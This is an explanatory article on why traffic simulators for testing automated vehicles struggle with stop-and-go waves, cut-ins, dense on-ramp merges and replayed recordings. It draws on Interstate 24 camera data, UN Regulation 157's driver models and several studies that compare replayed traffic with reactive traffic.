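In light traffic, drivers mostly change lanes by choice. *Exploring the stimulative effect on following drivers in a consecutive lane-change* (2022) distinguishes these discretionary changes, made for speed, comfort or safety, from mandatory ones, made to stay on a route. Both kinds occur at any density, but they get harder as gaps shrink. At 30 metres per second, an IDM driver leaves a gap of 85 metres, and another car can move in with little effect on anyone. At 5 metres per second the gap is 10 metres, so a five-metre car in the middle of it would have only 2.5 metres in front and 2.5 metres behind.

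Drivers on a busy ramp begin to merge even when the gap is smaller than they would normally accept, according to *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020). *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) cites research in which merging drivers passed slower highway traffic while looking for a gap, and accepted smaller gaps as they neared the end of the ramp lane. If no gap is large enough, a driver may force a way in, so that the driver behind has to yield. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* describes this as frequent where heavy trucks enter a motorway.

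The IDM contains none of this, because it calculates only how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind one other vehicle. *Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the IDM omits sideways movement, vehicles other than the one directly ahead, and the shape of the road.

Even for plain car-following, one set of parameter values may not fit every condition. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, point out that a driver who comes up behind a slower vehicle may brake gently, hold speed for a moment, or accelerate to change lanes. The IDM returns a single acceleration for that situation. If half the drivers in a recording brake at 1 metre per second squared and the other half accelerate at 1, a model fitted to all of them does neither.

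Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives the driver two hidden states that change over time: a driving style, such as steady following or aggressive acceleration, and a traffic condition, such as free flow, congestion or stop-and-go. Each combination has its own IDM values, and the model switches between combinations with probabilities learned from data. When fitted to the German drone recordings of Krajewski and colleagues, the model identified recognisable driving styles. However, those recordings show each vehicle too briefly to include many examples of a driver passing from open road into a jam.

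Results from Treiber and colleagues suggest that so much detail may not be necessary. They simulated identical drivers in a single lane, changed only the desired time headway to suit each road and its bottlenecks, and reproduced the main patterns of congestion on several German highways. They concluded that neither lane changes nor differences between drivers are needed to explain why jams form. However, their comparison was qualitative and concerned traffic as a whole. The IDM may be nearly enough for a tester who wants jams in roughly the right places, but testing whether a particular driver will yield to a merging truck requires a model of that decision. The mix of scenes also matters for a model that learns from simulated driving, and Qiu and colleagues balance dense and sparse scenes when they train PHASE.

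### What the cameras on Interstate 24 recorded

Until recently, researchers had few recordings long enough to follow a traffic wave from beginning to end. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a permanent installation on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, that records every vehicle on 4.2 miles (6.75 km) of highway. It has 276 cameras on 40 poles, and software turns the video into vehicle positions. The first release covers 47 hours and about 600,000 vehicles over ten days. By comparison, one NGSIM recording covers 640 metres for 45 minutes.

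The collection has since grown. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from 2024 to produce more than 500,000 vehicle paths through stop-and-go traffic.

The recordings show that a small incident can disturb traffic far upstream. On 21 November 2022, a large object fell from a pickup truck into one lane, and someone cleared it within about two and a half minutes. Gloudemans and colleagues found that speeds upstream then swung between 8 and 43 mph (14 and 68 km/h), with slowdowns about five minutes apart. After a serious rear-end crash that same morning, speeds swung between zero and 15 mph about every two minutes. In both cases, the waves moved upstream at 12 to 13 mph (about 20 km/h).

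That is faster than the 16 km/h given by the IDM's typical values. Trucks may account for part of the difference, since they make up 10 to 15% of the traffic there. If one vehicle in eight is a 16-metre truck, the average standing vehicle takes up 8.4 metres instead of 7, and the wave speed rises to 19 km/h. Trucks also pull away more slowly than cars, which would partly cancel this effect.

Ji and colleagues wrote a program to find every wave in six days of the recordings. The program marks each place and time where traffic is slower than a chosen speed, then joins neighbouring marks into one wave. With a threshold of 15 mph (24 km/h), it found 61 waves in the innermost lane on 22 November and 105 a week later, when traffic was slower. Raising the threshold to 40 mph reduces the 22 November count to 35, partly because neighbouring waves merge.

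Many waves travelled for miles, and some split and merged several times. Waves also tended to widen, because the edge where drivers slow down moved upstream slightly faster than the edge where they speed up. In the innermost lane the difference was about half a mile per hour, enough to lengthen a wave by 300 metres while it crossed the recorded stretch. The outermost lane had more waves, but they travelled less far, perhaps because vehicles join and leave that lane at the ramps.

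The recordings are better evidence about waves than about individual drivers. Overpasses hide vehicles, poles sway, and the software often loses a vehicle and picks it up again as a new one, so one trip may be split into several pieces. In one check against hand-marked positions, 87% of the software's positions were within a metre. Such errors hardly affect a lane's average speed, but an error of one metre is half the gap between two cars stopped two metres apart.

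### Feeding a recorded wave into a simulator

*Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (Richardson, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses these recordings to put an automated vehicle inside a real traffic wave. The researchers recreated a one-mile, ramp-free stretch of Interstate 24 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with three-dimensional graphics and vehicle physics.

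Simulating every vehicle on that mile, and making a wave arise at the right moment, would be difficult. Richardson and colleagues instead simulate only the vehicles within 150 metres of the vehicle under test, ahead and behind. Beyond each end of this window is a 50-metre strip that they call a ghost cell. Vehicles in the ghost cells exist only as entries in a list, and a separate program updates the list from the recording as the window moves along the road. The exchange at the edges works as follows:

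1. When a recorded vehicle crosses from a ghost cell into the window, the program creates it in CARLA and gives it a push to bring it up to its recorded speed.
2. From then on, CARLA's own traffic software steers it and controls its speed.
3. The foremost simulated vehicle in each lane takes its target speed from the recorded vehicle ahead of it, so a wave in the recording slows that vehicle first and then the ones behind.
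4. When a vehicle leaves the window, the program deletes it from CARLA.

The researchers ran two 30-second scenes and compared the results with the recording by eye. In light traffic, the simulated vehicle's path was consistent with the real ones. In the second scene, a wave was moving through the carpool lane, and the real car nearly stopped while the simulated one only slowed. CARLA treats all lanes alike, so its drivers had left the carpool lane for emptier ones, which thinned out the jam. The simulated car also began the scene at a standstill because the push did not work reliably.

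The method is a practical way to bring recorded congestion to the edge of a small simulated scene, but it does not yet reproduce the wave inside the scene. Richardson and colleagues plan to replace CARLA's traffic software with IDM drivers and better lane-changing rules.

The ghost cells are also limited because they are a form of log replay, which the program reloads from the recording whatever happens in the window. If the vehicle under test brakes sharply and starts a new wave, the wave ends 150 metres behind the vehicle, where traffic still follows the recording.

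### What a short scene leaves out

A stop-and-go wave on Interstate 24 moves about 45 metres in an eight-second scene and 170 metres in a 30-second one, and takes about 20 minutes to cross the recorded stretch. A driver in stop-and-go traffic may wait two to five minutes between slowdowns, so a 30-second scene covers at most about a quarter of a cycle. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei et al., 2026) likewise objects that the 9-to-20-second scenes in a benchmark for automated driving are too short to capture a full cycle.

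Testing with too few vehicles is as much of a problem as testing for too short a time. Suppose a dip in speed grows by 3% per car in one traffic model and shrinks by 3% per car in another. After ten cars, a dip of 1 metre per second has become 1.3 in the first model and 0.7 in the second, and ordinary variation between drivers could easily hide that difference. After 100 cars, the first model has a jam and the second has smooth traffic. Both models could still score equally well on short recorded scenes.

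Many safety tests may not need a simulator that handles both open road and traffic jams. A tester can place a slow queue ahead of the vehicle under test and check whether the vehicle brakes in time, without simulating how the queue formed. But the tester then has to choose the queue's speed and how abruptly it begins, and a short scene doesn't show how often a vehicle would meet such a queue.

It also cannot show how the test vehicle affects the traffic behind it. A vehicle that brakes slightly harder than the one ahead can pass every short test and still make jams worse. Richardson and colleagues cite experiments in which commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, amplified disturbances this way.

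### Congestion on city streets

City traffic also stops and starts, but signals determine much of when and where this happens. Oregon DOT's *Analysis Procedures Manual Version 2* (2025) treats highways as roads with uninterrupted flow, where no signal, roundabout or other junction control can require traffic to stop or yield. Engineers also grade uninterrupted roads by traffic density and interrupted roads by delay. In calculations by North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT), the second-worst grade ends at 45 vehicles per mile on an uninterrupted road and at an average delay of 80 seconds per vehicle on an interrupted one.

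A simulator can take the timing of traffic signals as an input. If 600 cars per hour arrive in a lane and the light is red for 42 seconds, seven cars will be waiting when it turns green. They pull away one after another, just as cars leave a highway jam, and the seventh starts after about 11 seconds. If the simulated drivers are 10% too slow to pull away, the seventh car starts about one second late. As long as the queue clears before the next red light, this error doesn't carry over into the next signal cycle.

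When more cars arrive at a traffic light than can pass during the green, the queue carries over to the next cycle and may reach back to the previous junction. Simulation errors can then build up in a city too, though the signals still determine when each queue stops and starts. On a highway, a queue's movement depends on its drivers, and an error in simulating how they follow one another can grow for as long as the stop-and-go wave lasts.

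## What makes cut-ins and dense merges hard to simulate?

Cut-ins and dense merges are hard to simulate because a small error can change the outcome between just two vehicles. In a cut-in, it can determine within two seconds whether they collide, whereas an equally small error takes many vehicles and several minutes to grow into a traffic jam. In a dense merge, it can change which of two drivers goes first, and therefore what every driver behind them has to do.

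### The braking a cut-in requires

The danger of a cut-in depends on the gap when the other vehicle enters the lane and the difference in speed, which determine how hard the driver behind must brake. It also depends on how fast the other vehicle moves sideways and when the driver behind can recognise the lane change, which determine how much of the gap is left when braking starts.

If the other vehicle holds its speed, the driver behind needs a steady deceleration of at least

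deceleration = Δv² ÷ (2 × (s − Δv × t))

where s is the gap, Δv is the closing speed and t is the reaction time. The gap shrinks by Δv × t before the brakes act, and the driver has to lose the whole speed difference in the distance that remains.

Suppose the vehicle under test is travelling at 30 metres per second, another vehicle enters 20 metres ahead, and the reaction time is one second. The last column assumes that the vehicle under test can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared.

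| Speed of the other vehicle | Closing speed | Gap left after 1 s | Braking needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 5 m/s | 15 m | 0.8 m/s² | Gentle braking |
| 20 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m/s² | Hard braking |
| 19 m/s | 11 m/s | 9 m | 6.7 m/s² | Barely avoids a crash |
| 18 m/s | 12 m/s | 8 m | 9 m/s² | Crash at about 6 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 5 m | 22.5 m/s² | Crash at about 12 m/s |

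No ordinary car can brake at 22.5 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of gravity. But the middle rows matter more for simulation. If the real driver entered at 20 metres per second and the simulated one enters at 18, that 10% error turns hard braking into a crash. At 20 metres per second, a cut-in three metres closer or a reaction 0.3 seconds later would also raise the required braking to 7.1 metres per second squared, just past the limit.

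The same 10% error matters little in a mild cut-in. Slowing the other vehicle from 25 to 22.5 metres per second raises the braking needed from 0.8 to 2.3 metres per second squared, which is still comfortable. A simulator can therefore reproduce most cut-ins well and still give the wrong number of crashes, because crashes come from the few cases near the limit. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a 20% error in reproducing interactions between vehicles led to an error of up to 135% in the safety result. That is a worst case, but the table shows how such a large error can arise.

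The braking needed also depends on what the other driver does after entering. If a driver who enters at 20 metres per second then accelerates at just 1 metre per second squared, the braking needed falls from 5 to 2.9 metres per second squared. A simulation in which background vehicles hold their speed after every cut-in will make some harmless events look dangerous.

### When a lane change becomes visible

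Drivers drift a little within their lanes, so the driver behind has to tell the start of a lane change from ordinary wandering. A 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It reaches the lane marking in 1.7 seconds if it moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, but in only 0.4 seconds at 2 metres per second. If every simulated lane change follows the same smooth curve, the vehicle under test always gets the same warning and never faces an abrupt lane change.

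*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) says that a key challenge is specifying when a driver considers that another vehicle has begun to change lanes. The paper examines 38 near-crashes recorded in a US study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In 63% of them, the driver began to brake while the other vehicle was still entirely in its own lane. Position alone is therefore a poor trigger for a simulated driver's response, because people evidently react to movement before a vehicle crosses the line.

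### Where regulators draw the line

If some cut-ins are unavoidable, a regulator has to decide which crashes count against an automated vehicle. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads with separated directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation requires that these systems not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

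For cut-ins, the regulation turns this into a formula. The system must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > Δv ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision (TTC) is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule applies only if that vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment. Multiplying both sides by the closing speed gives the gap a vehicle needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds.

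In the worked example, a vehicle that enters at 20 metres per second has a TTC of 2.0 seconds, above the limit of 1.18, so the system must avoid a crash. At 15 metres per second, the TTC is 1.33 seconds and the limit is 1.6, so the formula does not require the system to avoid one. The threshold is an entry speed of about 16.5 metres per second, compared with about 18.9 for a one-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The regulation is stricter mainly because the system is expected to use the 0.72 seconds of visible movement before the wheel reaches the reference point.

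An annex to the regulation also includes two computer models of a "competent and careful human driver" as guidance. A tester simulates a cut-in with one of these models in place of the automated system. If the model driver crashes, the cut-in counts as unpreventable, although under the annex, automated systems are still expected to avoid some of these crashes.

The two models work differently:

- **The threshold model** ignores sideways movement until the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the TTC is below two seconds. Its braking rises to about 7.6 metres per second squared over 0.6 seconds.
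- **The fuzzy model** predicts whether the two vehicles' paths will meet and grades the danger on a scale from 0 to 1. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, it brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 metres per second squared for a possible conflict and up to 6 for an imminent one. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, applies the regulation's two models to motorway driving.

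### Are the model drivers competent and careful?

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on their 38 near-crashes. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at constant speed until the model applied the brakes. The other vehicle repeated its recorded path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

The threshold model did not brake in four events, none of which led to a crash. In the other 34, it usually braked later than the human driver, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and it crashed in three where the human did not. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it usually braked earlier than the human, by a median of 0.7 seconds. In one event it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

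When a vehicle is near its braking limit, reacting half a second later can cause a crash. In the worked example with the other vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, a 0.5-second delay doubles the required braking from 5 to 10 metres per second squared, and the vehicle crashes. Reacting 0.7 seconds earlier reduces the required braking to 2.9 metres per second squared.

All three of the threshold model's crashes involved vehicles moving sideways quickly, because the model has a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds. With the lane and car widths used above, a vehicle drifting across at 0.5 metres per second is only 10 centimetres over the line when the model begins to brake, while one moving at 2 metres per second is already entirely in the new lane. Olleja and colleagues recommend using a measure of urgency, such as sideways speed, so that the model reacts sooner when the situation develops faster.

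A model driver that reacts too late makes the test too lenient, because crashes that a careful person would avoid count as unpreventable. The test may also be too strict if the model reacts too early, because the model can then avoid crashes that a careful person could not. For example, if a car drifts slightly towards the next lane, settles, and darts across two seconds later, the fuzzy model may already have slowed down at the first drift, when a careful human would have seen no reason to.

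The threshold model's late reactions are harder to defend than the fuzzy model's early ones. Two-thirds of the drivers in the near-crashes were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably no safer than average, so a careful driver should react earlier than these drivers did. However, in everyday German highway traffic, the fuzzy model also reacted to vehicles that never left their lanes. The near-crash sample is small, and it excludes events in which the driver steered to safety, because neither model can steer.

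The choice of scenarios also affects the outcome. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined different ways of describing the regulation's scenarios with numbers, and found that their effect on the results depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the pass criteria. A test that varies the gap and the speed but keeps the sideways speed constant would not expose the threshold model's main weakness.

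### Gaps and deadlines on a ramp

In a cut-in, one driver acts and the other responds, but a dense merge requires both drivers to act because no gap is large enough until someone makes room.

Models of merging usually start from gap acceptance theory. Sun, Zuo and colleagues, in *Modeling and Predicting Stochastic Merging Behaviors at Freeway On-Ramp Bottlenecks*, summarise it as a rule that a driver merges when a gap exceeds a certain size, the critical gap. If a driver at 10 metres per second wants one second of clearance ahead and one behind, a five-metre car needs a gap of 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 metres. Drivers who follow the IDM with its typical values leave 18 metres at that speed, so this driver would never find a gap among them.

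Real drivers do merge in such traffic, partly because their critical gap, the smallest gap they will accept, changes as they try to merge. Sun and colleagues found that repeatedly rejected gaps had a large influence on estimates of the critical gap. A driver who has rejected three gaps may accept a fourth of the same size, and a model with a single fixed threshold cannot represent that change.

Drivers are also under pressure to merge before the ramp lane ends. At 10 metres per second, a driver reaches the end of a 200-metre lane in 20 seconds. A driver who waits too long and has to stop then needs a much larger gap. A car that accelerates from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared takes five seconds to reach 10 metres per second, and traffic already moving at that speed gains 25 metres on it in that time.

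*Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) describes three places where drivers merge in recordings of German ramps. Some merge aggressively near the start of the lane, some watch the traffic and merge in the middle, and some yield until a safe gap appears, often near the end. A driver who merges late may therefore start out cautious and become desperate as the lane runs out.

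The end of the ramp is also not always a strict deadline for merging. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* uses recordings from a congested Chinese ramp, where some drivers finished merging after the ramp had ended by driving across a painted area closed to traffic. A simulation that puts an invisible wall at the end of the ramp can't reproduce these merges.

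### Negotiating by speed

Traffic law does not settle every merge, partly because some drivers do not know it. In *An Exploratory Survey of Drivers' Knowledge of Right of Way*, only 69.4% of 530 Ohio drivers could identify a vehicle that was merging correctly.

Drivers on a ramp and on the highway can rarely talk to each other, so they have to judge each other's intentions largely from movement. Suppose two cars are both 50 metres from the point where their lanes join, travelling at 10 metres per second. If both hold that speed, they arrive together after five seconds. If one speeds up by 0.5 metres per second and the other slows down by as much, they arrive half a second apart, with about five metres between their front bumpers. The drivers then know who will go first, and the one behind only has to slow a little more to complete the merge. If both speed up by the same amount, they stay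 level and have less time to resolve the conflict.

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) describes an experiment that isolates this exchange. Nine pairs of people viewed a simplified merge from above and used pedals to control the speed of two cars. The researchers chose starting positions and speeds so that the cars would collide if neither driver changed speed. Headsets playing music kept the drivers from hearing each other, so any agreement about who went first had to come from the way the cars moved.

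Speed changes this small are hard to simulate. A random error of 0.5 metres per second hardly affects ordinary following, but here it is as large as the speed change that signals a driver's intent, so the automated vehicle may mistake it for an offer to yield or a refusal.

### Why MOBIL stalls or forces its way in

Many simulators decide lane changes with a rule. One of the best known is MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", which *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* presents as an addition to car-following models such as the IDM. A simulated driver changes lanes only if the change is both safe and worthwhile:

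safe: ã_n ≥ −b_safe

worthwhile: (ã_c − a_c) + p × [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a, ã | Acceleration without the lane change, and with it |
| c | The driver who is considering the change |
| n | The new follower, behind that driver in the target lane |
| o | The old follower, behind that driver in the present lane |
| p | Politeness: how much weight the driver gives to the two followers |
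| b_safe | The hardest braking the driver may impose on the new follower |
| Δa_th | The smallest advantage that justifies a change |

Suppose a driver stuck behind a truck could accelerate by 1 metre per second squared more in the next lane. Changing lanes would reduce the new follower's acceleration by 0.5 and increase the old follower's by 0.2. With a politeness of 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5 + 0.2) = 0.85. The driver changes lanes if this total exceeds a threshold, say 0.1, and the new follower does not have to brake too hard.

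This works well when changing lanes is optional, but it fails in a dense merge. Suppose IDM drivers are travelling at 10 metres per second with 18-metre gaps, and a five-metre car on the ramp matches their speed. In the middle of a gap, the car would have 6.5 metres in front and 6.5 behind, and under the IDM the new follower would brake at 4.9 metres per second squared. If b_safe is 3, which is also the limit in UN Regulation 157 for ordinary lane changes by an automated vehicle, the car has to stay on the ramp.

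Entering further forward does not help, because the new follower needs eight metres behind the merging car to keep its braking within the limit. That leaves five metres ahead of the merging car, which would then have to brake at 8.7 metres per second squared, so the change is not worthwhile.

The simulated driver therefore continues to the end of the ramp and stops. The safety condition then requires 28 metres behind the merging car, because the next driver is approaching at 10 metres per second. In a stream of identical drivers, the car waits forever because they never leave a large enough gap. If the simulator reproduced the uneven gaps of real traffic, the car would eventually merge, but it might wait much longer than a person would.

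A modeller can end the stalling by raising b_safe to 5 and adding a large bonus for leaving the ramp. The merging car then forces its way into an 18-metre gap and makes the driver behind brake at 4.9 metres per second squared. If that driver had travelled 1 metre per second slower for the previous seven seconds, the gap would have been 25 metres and the braking only 1.6. Neither setting produces this slight early slowing, because an IDM driver does not respond to the merging car until that car is in the lane. The politeness parameter p does not help either, because it describes how considerate the merging driver is, not whether other drivers will make room.

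Simulated drivers that don't account for merging vehicles can also cause crashes. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) reports such collisions in a simulated highway merge that included plain IDM drivers.

One remedy is to make highway drivers look at the ramp. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) adds a cooperation value c, between 0 and 1, to the IDM. The highway driver estimates when each car will reach the merge point and treats the merging car as the vehicle ahead if

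merging car's time < c × highway car's time

If the merging car is three seconds away and the highway car is four seconds away, a highway driver with c = 1 yields and one with c = 0.5 does not. With c = 0.8, the limit is 3.2 seconds, so the highway driver starts to yield if the merging car speeds up slightly and cuts its time from 3.3 to 3.1 seconds. This crude form of signalling lets one driver's speed influence the other before they share a lane.

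The rule still needs realistic values of c, and researchers often do not check such values against real merges. The review *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) finds that studies of cooperative merging tend to use the IDM as passive background traffic without calibrating it for close interaction. Similarly, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) took its MOBIL values from earlier research because the German drone recordings contained too few lane changes for a reliable estimate.

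### How often real drivers make room

*On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* classifies 789 of 1,077 merges at the Chinese site (73%) as courteous, meaning the driver behind let the merging car in. In the other 288, classified as rude, the driver behind passed the merging car after its front wheel had crossed the line, and the merging car took the next gap.

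These figures probably understate how often drivers refuse to yield. The count starts when the merging car's wheel crosses the line, so it misses anyone who closed a gap before then. Even in a rude merge, the driver behind the next gap usually slows down to let the car in. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure each highway driver's chance of yielding, and it would be a mistake to use it that way in a simulator.

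Rude merges were also more common near the end of the ramp, where merging drivers had less room to wait. Merging cars travelled 27.5 metres along the road during a rude merge and 18.4 metres during a courteous one. But both kinds ended with similar gaps ahead and behind, so a simulator that reproduced only the final gaps could still get the negotiation between drivers wrong.

A highway driver can also make room for a merging vehicle by changing lanes. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, measured how often drivers do this when they are within 60 metres behind a merging vehicle for more than five seconds. Drivers changed lanes in 80 of 3,411 cases (2.3%) at US ramps and in 55 of 702 (7.8%) at German ones. The difference may reflect the particular ramps and traffic as much as national habits, but it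 is still risky to use a rate measured in one country as the default for another.

Cut-ins and dense merges are hard to model because they are rare. Holley and colleagues could not tune a single version of the lane-change model MOBIL to properly cover both drivers who stay in their lane and drivers who move over, so they made a version for each. A simulator that includes both versions still needs a way to decide which one each driver gets.

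Traffic as a whole is more predictable than individual drivers. Cassidy and Ahn studied four merges, including two on Interstate 80 near San Francisco, and found that ramp and highway drivers took turns in a fixed ratio at each site, though the ratio differed between sites. A modeller can therefore measure the ratio at a particular ramp and check whether the simulated traffic reproduces it.

A simulation can match the real ratio of ramp cars to highway cars at a merge and still produce unrealistic encounters. Suppose one ramp car enters for every highway car that passes. If drivers alternate strictly, no merging driver waits for more than one car. If each highway driver instead has a 50% chance of yielding, about one merging driver in 16 is refused four times in a row. The average ratio is the same, but only random yielding often leaves an automated vehicle at the end of its lane without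 a gap.

Traffic density also matters, though there is less evidence about it in these studies. The Chinese merges all took place in congestion. If a simulation used a yielding rate measured in congestion for an open road, drivers would brake for no reason, because the gaps there are already large enough. Using an open-road rate in a traffic jam would leave cars stranded on the ramp.

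## What goes wrong when recorded traffic is played back?

Log replay avoids having to model how drivers yield, but replayed vehicles do not react to the vehicle under test. A recording also contains only what happened while the cameras were running.

### A crash that nobody caused

In a replayed scene, the vehicle under test replaces one recorded vehicle. Suppose the human driver of that vehicle held 30 metres per second, and another car followed 30 metres behind at the same speed. The vehicle under test starts in the same place but slows at 1 metre per second squared to 25 metres per second, perhaps to leave a longer gap to the traffic ahead. The slowdown takes five seconds and shortens the gap behind by 12.5 metres. The replayed follower continues at 30 metres per second, closes the remaining 17.5 metres in another 3.5 seconds, and hits the vehicle under test 8.5 seconds after the slowdown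 began.

Neither vehicle drove badly. A real driver who copied the slowdown one second late would have ended up 25 metres behind, with a headway of one second, and would never have braked harder than 1 metre per second squared.

If the vehicle under test falls behind the human driver's recorded position for any reason, the replayed follower will hit it once the shortfall exceeds the gap the follower kept. Getting ahead of the recorded position is less of a problem, because the vehicle under test can detect the replayed vehicle in front and brake for it. False collisions should therefore come mostly from behind.

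### A gap that opens by itself

Replay can also make a test too easy. Suppose highway cars five metres long are travelling at 10 metres per second with 18-metre gaps. In the recording, a driver on the ramp matched their speed and edged forward. One highway driver slowed to let the car in, then dropped back to the normal 18 metres behind it. The gap between that driver's car and the next highway car ahead therefore grew from 18 metres to 18 + 5 + 18 = 41 metres.

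In the replay, the vehicle under test can drive along the ramp without showing any intention to merge, and the 41-metre space still opens beside it. It can then move into the middle of that space, with 18 metres in front and 18 behind, and the simulator records a smooth merge. On a real road, the highway driver would have had no reason to slow down, and the vehicle under test would still face an 18-metre gap.

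If the vehicle under test reaches the same point three seconds later than the human did, it is 30 metres further back, beside the next gap. The recorded driver behind that gap never slowed for anyone, so the gap stays at 18 metres whatever the vehicle does. The same merge can be trivial or nearly impossible, depending on how closely the vehicle matches the human's timing.

Replayed traffic can cause problems in training as well as testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* warns that a driving model trained in replayed traffic may learn to wait for a guaranteed gap instead of learning to negotiate for one.

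### How many collisions replay adds

Li and colleagues measured the effect by running the same tests with replayed and with reactive traffic. They used four planners and 55 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Each planner drove each scene three times for up to 12 seconds, twice with slightly different starting positions and speeds. After removing a few runs with technical faults, they had 656 pairs of runs.

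Under replay, between 39% and 47% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, and 98% of the no-fault ones were rear-end collisions. That figure is partly due to the definition of fault, since a collision counted as no-fault only if the planner's vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. A more informative result is that only 6% of these collisions followed braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. Most of the manoeuvres that led to a crash were fairly gentle, like the slowdown in the worked example.

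With reactive traffic instead of replay, no-fault collisions fell from 195 to 9, while collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. According to the paper's summary, this shows that replay under-counts at-fault collisions. That conclusion is weak because the increase is small enough to be chance, and because the reactive version adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving nearby, which gives the planner more vehicles to hit.

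The choice of reactive traffic also affects test results. When Li and colleagues replaced theirs with just three IDM cars, about half the runs switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated tests unchanged. The sparse traffic raised one planner's score from 0.44 to 0.59. The swap changed the number of vehicles as well as their behaviour, so it does not isolate the effect of the driving model. The researchers did not test whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving.

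A second study chose scenes in which replay was likely to fail. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, used nuPlan, a collection of drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They had a planner propose paths that differed from the recorded one, and kept those that were physically possible and stayed on the road but came into conflict with the replayed traffic. People then checked each path by hand. The 2,636 resulting scenes fall into three groups:

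- In 937, the vehicle under test keeps roughly to the recorded path but drives faster or slower, or stops.
- In 900, it drives in the same general direction but further to one side, for example after a lane change.
- In 799, it goes a different way, such as taking another turn.

Replay produced a collision in 83% of these scenes, and a time to collision below half a second in 98%. The researchers selected the scenes for conflict, so these figures do not show how often replay fails in ordinary tests. Still, many of the collisions would have been prevented if the background vehicles had reacted. Under replay, an average of 0.98 background vehicles per scene were at fault in a collision with the vehicle under test, compared with 0.14 to 0.62 when learned models drove the background vehicles.

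The third set of results comes from software already in commercial use. *Apollo World* (2026), by Baidu's World Model Team, describes a simulator built on data from Apollo Go, a robotaxi service that operates in 30 cities. The researchers tested the robotaxis' own driving software and reported how many scenes it completed without a collision:

| Scenes | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
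| Ordinary driving | 92.32% | 98.94% |
| Recorded traffic conflicts | 0% | 93.68% |

In ordinary driving, reactive traffic cut the collision rate from 7.7% to 1.1%. It prevented 86.54% of the replay collisions, which accounts for almost the whole fall, so it could have caused new collisions in only about three scenes in 10,000. The 0% in the second row suggests the researchers built this set from scenes where replay fails.

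The robotaxi software collided much less often under replay than Li and colleagues' planners did. One likely reason is that it drives more like the vehicles in its recordings, so it falls behind its recorded position less often. The tests also differed in many other ways, so the two collision rates are not directly comparable.

A high pass rate does not prove that the reactive traffic is realistic, because vehicles that always gave way would also prevent collisions. *Apollo World* penalizes its background vehicles for colliding during training and lets testers adjust their aggressiveness. In a set of scenes with dense interactions, the collision rate was 2.1% at the most cautious setting, 3.8% at the normal one and 15.6% at the most aggressive. Replay has no such setting, but its results are wrong whenever another driver would have reacted.

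### Is the problem worse on highways?

All three sets of results come from city driving or city-centred services, and none of the collision figures separates highways from other roads, so they cannot show whether replay fails more often on highways. However, the rule about falling behind gives a rough idea of when replay would fail there. The table shows how much slower, on average, the vehicle under test must drive than the human did for a replayed follower to hit it within eight seconds.

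| Traffic | Speed | Gap behind | Average loss of speed that causes a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 10 m/s | 15 m | 1.9 m/s (19%) |
| Open highway | 30 m/s | 45 m | 5.6 m/s (19%) |
| Highway traffic jam | 5 m/s | 10 m | 1.3 m/s (25%) |

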